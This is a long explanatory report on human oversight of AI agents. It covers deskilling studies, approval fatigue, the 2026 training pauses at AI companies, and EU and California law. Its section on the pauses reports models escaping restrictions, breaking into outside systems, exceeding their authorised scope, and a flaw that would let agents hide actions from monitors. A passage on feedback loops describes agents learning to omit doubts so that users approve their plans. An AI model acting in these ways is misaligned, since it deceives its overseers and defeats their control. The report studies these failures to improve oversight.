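A newer study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

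| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After the AI was removed, their rate looked higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for things like the patients' age and reason for the examination. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout.

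The two studies differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once the AI is gone. They mention an earlier finding that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance when the system is on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without the AI, and that habit should be easier to break than a lost skill is to regain.

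The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If so, they wouldn't be expected to lose skill by using it. The results also don't rule out a modest loss. After the AI was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from about 28 to 23 percent. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies just below that range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

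Ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling among the inexperienced doctors, because on average more than a year passed between the first and last phases. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The Norwegian design is more relevant to whether people can take a job back from a machine, and its result is encouraging. But each doctor used the AI for only 69 to 312 examinations, and all had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. The trial therefore can't show what happens after ten years of AI use, or to doctors who have never worked without AI.

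Evidence from pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. Supervising an AI agent depends almost entirely on these more fragile thinking skills.

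### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors need to know the subject, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about its plans. The more work they hand to the agent, the less they practise any of this. Approval fatigue also wears down their attention.

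The paper also describes a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions and judge agents partly by how seldom users object. Suppose users approve an agent's plan 80 percent of the time when its description mentions a doubt, and 97 percent of the time when the description leaves the doubt out. If the company counts every approval as a success, training will favour leaving the doubt out. Tired users then see fewer reasons to hesitate and approve even more, which further trains the agent to omit doubts.

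One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so the harm will be modest and temporary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also cite developers who report struggling to stay attentive, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. They argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that better reasoning makes some errors more common, such as inventing tools that don't exist.

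The comparison with search engines is persuasive, since habits learned from reading results may not help someone judge a plan. It shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. The reports of inattention are self-reported. The brain study measured people writing essays, and weaker connectivity during that task doesn't show that they would later be worse at spotting a machine's mistakes. The argument about speed could also support the opposite conclusion, because a much better agent may make fewer of the errors that people used to catch.

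It remains a conjecture that people who supervise agents for months or years become worse at it, though researchers have measured parts of the argument. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session wore on, and after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas when they worked without it. But fatigue within a session can disappear overnight, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers with more experience of agents fixed as many hidden defects as those with less, which supports neither steady decline nor successful adaptation.

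The feedback loop is even more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Each link is plausible, but their position paper has no experiment of its own. A company could test the claim by planting the same kinds of error in its reviewers' work now and a year from now, and comparing the results with those of similar staff who still do the work by hand.

### The cost of stopping

Even a company with skilled and attentive staff may have too few of them to switch its agent off. If the invoice company with 100,000 payments a day had kept 20 clerks who still knew how to process an invoice by hand in ten minutes, they could pay 960 invoices in an eight-hour day, less than 1 percent of the total. The company would need about 2,100 clerks to replace the agent completely.

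The company wouldn't have faced this problem in the first year, when the agent handled a few hundred invoices and a clerk approved them all. Stopping the agent became more disruptive because the company took on work it could do only with the agent. It can still limit the disruption by keeping an older version of the agent, or by paying the largest and most urgent invoices by hand while the rest wait. A hospital can't make its patients wait a week for a diagnosis, though a supplier may tolerate a payment that late.

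Closer supervision usually costs less than stopping the agents. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, if running the agents costs $10 million, monitoring them costs about $2 million more. The company also says securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research.

### The pauses of 2026

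AI companies took back some control several times in 2026. OpenAI reported in July that a new model built for long tasks often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI ended internal access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to behave better over long tasks, and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then restored limited access, according to IT Brief UK.

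Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

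When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run and many projects involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and of preparing for similar progress elsewhere. OpenAI was evidently willing to pause for weeks even though it wanted to move fast.

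On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause followed the incident of 20 September. It stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it before ending the pause. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

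OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then, it had set teams of its own agents to attack its research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed these and cut its most advanced training off from the live internet, so models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't described what those safeguards would be.

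OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them. It published its account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs.

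Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back, and said its new safety requirements slow releases. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Such a review can stop a model before anyone has been harmed, unlike a pause after an accident.

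### Calls for a slower pace

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down the whole industry. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators even if other companies did not. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, posted "Dario is right".

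Others disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Later in the month, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The firm commitments covered the one measure that a company can take alone and that barely slows it down. Evaluators inside a company could still make coordination easier, because they could report a broken agreement much sooner than a rival would discover it. But there would first have to be an agreement on pace, and none of these responses produced one.

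### Why the companies could stop

The pauses show that people can take control back from advanced AI systems, at least for a few weeks, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Managers had a definite event to respond to, because the agents had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped their restrictions. A gradual loss of skill or a slow rise in small errors provides no such event. Few people had to agree to the pauses, because a company's leaders can stop its own training without asking competitors, customers or a legislature.

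Customers could also do without the paused work, most of which involved models they had never used. OpenAI's existing products stayed available, and its researchers could turn to other models, which took up most of the computing capacity freed by the August restrictions on Astra. The pauses therefore didn't test whether the company could work without AI. During the same months, Anthropic was making automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users, so people were handing over everyday decisions while the companies held back their newest models.

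OpenAI also relied on AI to regain control. Its agents searched for flaws in its security, and automated systems monitor its models and select which activity triggers an alert. The company expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its engineers could still understand and fix the flaws the agents found in September. If they come to depend on agents for the repairs too, they will have to trust one AI system to restrain another.

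Withdrawing a product that people already use would be a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, says the US government had Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos withdrawn in June and access returned in July with the government involved. One blog post isn't enough to establish this. If the post is right, customers can lose a model for about a month, although many could presumably switch to a competitor's. A hospital or a payment company that has built its work around one system would have fewer alternatives.

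OpenAI has built a smaller kind of reversal into Astra itself. According to *Path to Astra*, a monitor can pause a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised, and users of ChatGPT or Codex may then have to review the action before it continues. Control returns to a person who may not have looked at the task for an hour and must now judge the one step that the monitor flagged, which puts them in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators when an alarm went off.

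## Laws and designs meant to keep oversight effective

When a monitor pauses an agent and hands the task back to a person, she can use that control only if she understands the task and has time to judge it. Lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to make employers and software companies provide these conditions. Researchers have proposed ways of working that might meet them, but the evidence for each is uneven.

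### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select staff or assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

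The article also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a weak remedy. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling students they must check every instruction had no effect, and explaining the typical errors helped only partly.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4 percent, but if the second just trusts the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. Separate checking matters a great deal, since Skitka's pairs, who watched the same screen together, made as many errors as people working alone. The rule doesn't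 apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, though a false match can do particular harm in their work.

The law also places duties on companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, in a version from before the 2026 amendments, they must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If these organisations have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

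These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (in fields such as employment and education) and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, so their providers have 16 more months to comply.

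It is also unclear how regulators will decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can establish that a system has a stop button and that the overseer took a course. Anthropic's testers could have met both requirements and still approved most of the dangerous commands, and only an experiment would reveal this.

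Most of the agents described so far will probably fall outside these rules even after 2027. The Act doesn't class paying invoices or writing ordinary software as high-risk uses, although an agent doing either can cause large losses.

### Decisions that only look human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers, for example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision.

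The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee sign whatever the system decides. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, the agency told her the score and outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

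The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges also worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

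The bank had formal control over the loan, but the court asked who had real control, meaning whose work determined the outcome. The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. Agreement alone doesn't settle the question either. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, its loan officers may be deferring to the scores, or they may be reading every file and reaching the same decisions because the scores are accurate. The bank could find out by giving its officers practice files with deliberately wrong scores and checking whether they follow the file or the score.

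At the end of August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first such law in the country if enacted. If a system was the primary evaluator, a person would have to "review and corroborate" the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Workers would have the right to know if their employer had used AI to discipline or fire them, and could ask to see the data.

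Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. He has until 30 September to sign or veto the new bill, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). A signed bill takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless it sets another date.

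The protection SB 947 would give workers depends largely on how courts interpret the word "corroborate". Suppose a system reports that a warehouse worker was idle for three hours. A manager could review the report by rereading it and agreeing, but to corroborate it she would have to find evidence from another source, for example by asking the worker, who may have spent those hours helping a colleague in an area without sensors. If courts accept rereading as corroboration, an employer could comply by having a manager sign the report.

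### Green's case against requiring a human

Ben Green examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection is that these policies expect people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do.

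His second objection is that requiring a human check that doesn't work can do harm, because it makes a flawed or controversial system look acceptable. An agency that would have struggled to defend a faulty risk score can tell critics that an official always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can then blame the official, and nobody has to ask whether the agency should have used the score at all.

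Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. He calls this institutional oversight because it moves the main safeguard from the individual official to the body that decides whether to use the system.

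Experiments on automation bias strongly support the first objection, at least for people who review long runs of mostly correct output. The second is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have given up a bad system if no rule had let them point to a human reviewer. Some might have used the system with no reviewer at all.

His remedy also needs a fair standard of comparison. Officials make mistakes without algorithms too, so an agency that has to prove its new system safe may keep an old procedure that nobody ever tested. A better test would compare people working alone, the machine working alone, and the machine with its overseer. If the overseer makes the machine's results worse, as some radiologists in the mammography experiment did, the agency should not be able to cite her as a safeguard. Such a test takes time and money, and may need repeating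 when the software changes.

### How an override shifts blame

Officials who are blamed for a faulty algorithm are what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, which protects the technological system by letting its operator take the blame. Her cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that in both cases, attention fell more on the operators' mistakes than on the design of the systems that had confused them.

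A series of experiments published in the journal *Cognition*, and summarised in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), suggests that giving someone an override is enough to make others blame them more. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car, safer than human drivers, that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and half that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both cases, but less so when the car had a manual mode.

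The researchers found the same pattern with a surgical robot, a system that reads X-rays and one that picks shares. In another experiment, 454 Americans judged a case in which an autonomous car injured a child. An override led them to see the human as more of a cause of the accident and to imagine more easily that he could have prevented it. They blamed him more even when they had read that the AI was less likely than a person to make a mistake.

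Some of that blame may be fair. Someone who ignores a warning for a minute with her hand next to a working brake has done something wrong. But if she has half a second to react, the brake gives her no real control. Dinerstein quotes the researchers' conclusion that a manual mode often provides only an illusion of control. The results come from surveys of the public about imagined accidents, so they don't show how a judge would divide the damages after hearing expert evidence.

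If courts do follow the public's intuitions, an override could weaken a company's incentive to provide real oversight. An override that nobody can use in time prevents no accidents, but it might still lower the share of the loss that the company expects to bear.

People seem to want an override regardless. In a study of 97 Americans offered two otherwise identical self-driving cars that drove better than people, most preferred the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10 percent more. They may not have considered that the manual mode would also give them a larger share of the blame.

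### Conditions for effective oversight

A law that protects overseers from unfair blame needs some account of what they must be able to do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses an account by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the invoice clerk and compares them with the two articles of the AI Act.

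| Condition | What it means for the clerk | Closest duty in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can stop a payment before the money leaves | Power to override the output and halt the system; authority |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a bad invoice | Understanding of the system's limits and output; competence and training |
| Self-control | She isn't exhausted or distracted | Awareness of automation bias; "necessary support" |
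| Fitting intentions | She wants to catch errors, even if that slows payments | None that is explicit |

The Act covers the first two conditions fairly well. It does less to help a clerk who is tired after 400 invoices, and it doesn't directly address the motives of a clerk whose bonus depends on how many invoices she pays by Friday.

Faas and colleagues also ran four workshops in which groups of three computer scientists or psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Some also favoured answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may have made the work more bearable but is a poor way to find errors.

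In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a broader framework from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. It is harder to detect wrong output and decide whether to override it. It is harder still to know when to trust the system and when to intervene, up to the point where person and machine together do better than either would alone.

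These laws and designs also divide oversight among different people. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct the AI's report on one patient while a designer checks whether its accuracy is declining across many patients. A compliance officer can order the hospital to retrain the system in response to patients' reports. Each can see problems that the others can't. For instance, a recruiter who reads one application at a time may never notice that a hiring system rejects 40 percent of women and 30 percent of equally qualified men.

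The Dagstuhl framework gives organisations a definition and a template for recording who oversees what. It is still a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues list many open research problems, so a completed template is not evidence that the oversight works. They warn that oversight can introduce new errors, and that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

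### Deciding before seeing the answer

Mitchell and colleagues, who argued that oversight degrades the overseer, collected remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction. One is to have the reviewer record her decision before she sees the machine's, so that the machine's answer can't become her starting point. The company then has a record of what she thought at the time and can see where her decision differed from the machine's.

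The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient swap to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the advice, click to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise. Buçinca and colleagues call these obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think when they decide.

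Participants who faced these obstacles followed wrong advice less often than those who saw only the advice and an explanation. The main comparison combined all three obstacles, so it supports making people think in some way more strongly than it supports having them decide first. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more, so the method may do least for the reviewers who most need help.

Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A software company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most protective design. An employer can require that design, as it requires other tedious safety procedures, but a person using an agent at home will probably switch it off.

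The method is also slow, because working through an invoice without the agent's help takes the clerk as long as ten ordinary checks. The company could do this for its largest payments, but not for all 100,000. Deciding first also requires being able to do the task oneself, which rules out many of the people who use agents because they can't.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest lighter versions for other cases. The interface could let a person choose whether to see the AI's answer, or ask her at an important step what evidence would change her mind. They give no figures for how well such prompts work, and a busy reviewer might soon answer them as automatically as she clicks "approve".

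### Saving approval for costly or irreversible actions

A company can also ask people for approval less often and give them more time for each decision. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and would reserve human approval for decisions that need human judgement. Software can check the rest, such as whether a payment exceeds its budget.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save reviewers a lot of time. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8 percent of the agent actions it studied were irreversible. At that rate, if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing only the irreversible actions would take 16 minutes, compared with 33 hours for all of them.

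Evidence is mixed on whether people review more carefully when they get fewer prompts. Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands after answering 50 prompts, which suggests that fewer prompts should help. But in Yan's experiment, people who received ten requests instead of 18 were no stricter. Even rare prompts have to make the stakes clear to the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that prompts might also offer several courses of action, so that the reviewer has to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting one.

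The method can fail when a person or program misjudges which actions are dangerous. Sending a file to an auditor looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what an earlier step put in it. Twenty payments of $500 to the same new supplier may each fall below the approval limit, though they total $10,000. Limits on the total amount paid help with this second problem. In the file example, the agent could finish a coherent piece of work and present all the changes together before they take effect, so that the reviewer can see how the steps fit together.

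### Planted errors as a routine measurement

None of these designs shows a company whether its reviewers are catching mistakes. Real errors are a poor measure, because they are rare and the company doesn't know about the ones that everybody missed. If one invoice in 1,000 has an error, a clerk who checks 480 a day will see about ten bad ones in a month of 20 working days. Even if the company knew about all ten and she had caught eight, her true catch rate could easily be 55 or 95 percent.

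Planted errors solve both problems. If the company inserts five false invoices a day, it has 100 known errors after a month. A clerk who catches 80 of them has a catch rate of about 80 percent, give or take eight percentage points. Checking the false invoices takes her about five minutes a day, which costs the company $2.50. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving a reviewer who misses planted errors a break, a different task or more training.

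There is good evidence that planted errors work as a measuring tool, since Anthropic's test revealed a problem that approval rates could not. It is less certain that planting them routinely also improves people's work. It might, because it would raise the share of bad invoices from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 90, and reviewers tend to do better when errors are less rare. But then the share of errors that clerks catch would be measured while they expect to find some, and it might fall if the company stopped planting them.

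The company has to make sure a planted payment never goes out, even if the clerk approves it. It also has to keep inventing new kinds of error, or the clerks will learn to recognise the planted ones and miss everything else. The test also covers only the mistakes its designers thought of.

Constant testing is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the results to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of serving the purpose of the test. A clerk who can lose her job over one missed planted invoice has reason to hold up every invoice that looks slightly odd. The company could discourage this by also planting unusual but genuine invoices and counting how many she stops.

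Companies can also collect possible signs of fading attention without planting anything. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either change may instead reflect growing skill, so these signs are more useful for deciding whom to test than for concluding that someone's attention has faded.

A company can test the agent in a similar way. It can delete a file, ask the agent to summarise it, and see whether the agent admits that it can't. If the agent invents a summary, the company has found a failure that a reviewer reading the fluent result might have missed.

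### Practice and independence

Reviewers can recognise errors only while they still know how to do the work, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do it without AI. Doing so one day in every 20 would take up 5 percent of a company's reviewers' time. It could also put patients at risk in medicine. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients with AI than without it, so those who practise without it might miss growths in some patients. Practising on a simulator or old cases avoids that risk.

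There is little direct evidence that such practice is enough. The Polish doctors were still examining some patients without AI when their detection rate fell, so unaided work alone may not prevent a decline. Practice might do more if it includes feedback and focuses on the skills most likely to fade. For pilots, those were thinking skills more than handling the aircraft. A clerk would likewise gain more from sorting forged invoices from genuine ones, and learning which she got wrong, than from typing in payments.

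A reviewer's skill doesn't help if they don't want to find problems. Mitchell and colleagues propose barring anyone who benefits from an agent's work from approving it, and dropping targets that reward volume. At the software company that told developers to double their merged changes, those developers also reviewed one another's work. Each had a reason to approve changes quickly in the hope that others would do the same for theirs, although the study didn't test whether anyone did.

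An independent reviewer has no such reason, but she usually knows less about the work and takes longer to understand it. She may also stop too many payments if she gets blamed for every bad one she approves but not for the good ones she delays. To balance her incentives, the company has to count both kinds of mistake and accept that a careful reviewer will sometimes make a project late.

### When human checks only add delay

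Many developers and managers would object that all this slows the work down without making it safer. Sometimes they are right. The checking rule used *p* for the machine's error rate, *d* for the share of errors that a reviewer catches and *L* for the loss from each. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that she stops by mistake, and *M* the harm that each such stop does. Her review reduces harm only if

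*p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × M*

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the clerk stops 80 percent of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the good ones. She holds up more than 12 good payments for each bad one she catches. Her checking is worthwhile if a wrong payment costs $500 and a delay costs $5. If she catches only 13.6 percent of the wrong payments, she holds up about 73 good ones for each bad one, and the benefit nearly disappears even before counting her pay.

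In medicine, requiring a person's approval in advance can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system alerts surgeons to bleeding in the brain. A false alarm wastes half an hour of their time, but if a reviewer wrongly cancels a true alarm, the patient may die. The hospital should send the alert straight to the surgeons and have a person examine the scan afterwards. The same objection applies whenever errors do little harm or can be reversed, reviewers can't tell good output from bad, or waiting is dangerous.

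Some oversight can happen after a decision is made. Reviewing a month of results delays nobody and may reveal a pattern that no single approval would have shown. People affected by a decision can also correct it. A worker recorded as idle for three hours knows whether she was, and has a strong motive to report a mistake, so giving her the right to see the data and contest the decision is an easy way to find errors. However, this method misses errors that give people what they asked for, because a borrower who gets a loan she can't afford is unlikely to complain about her score.

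Others expect technology to make most human checks unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since clear summaries and logs do help reviewers. But they add that explanations can be wrong, can make people trust a system too much, and can't relieve the fatigue of a long session. They also answer the view that well-aligned AI will need no overseer, replying that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable and that approval from inattentive people is a poor signal for training it to be. That is a good reason to keep measuring human judgement now, but it doesn't show that oversight will always be worth the effort, because tests that don't depend on anyone's approval might show that a future system is reliable.

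The hardest cases are those in which a mistake can't be undone and nobody can judge the decision in time. If a rule required only a human approver, an agency could go ahead, and an official would sign each decision and take the blame. Under Green's rule, the agency would have to wait until it could show that some form of oversight worked. Meanwhile, it might go without a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, and people would be harmed by mistakes the system would have avoided.
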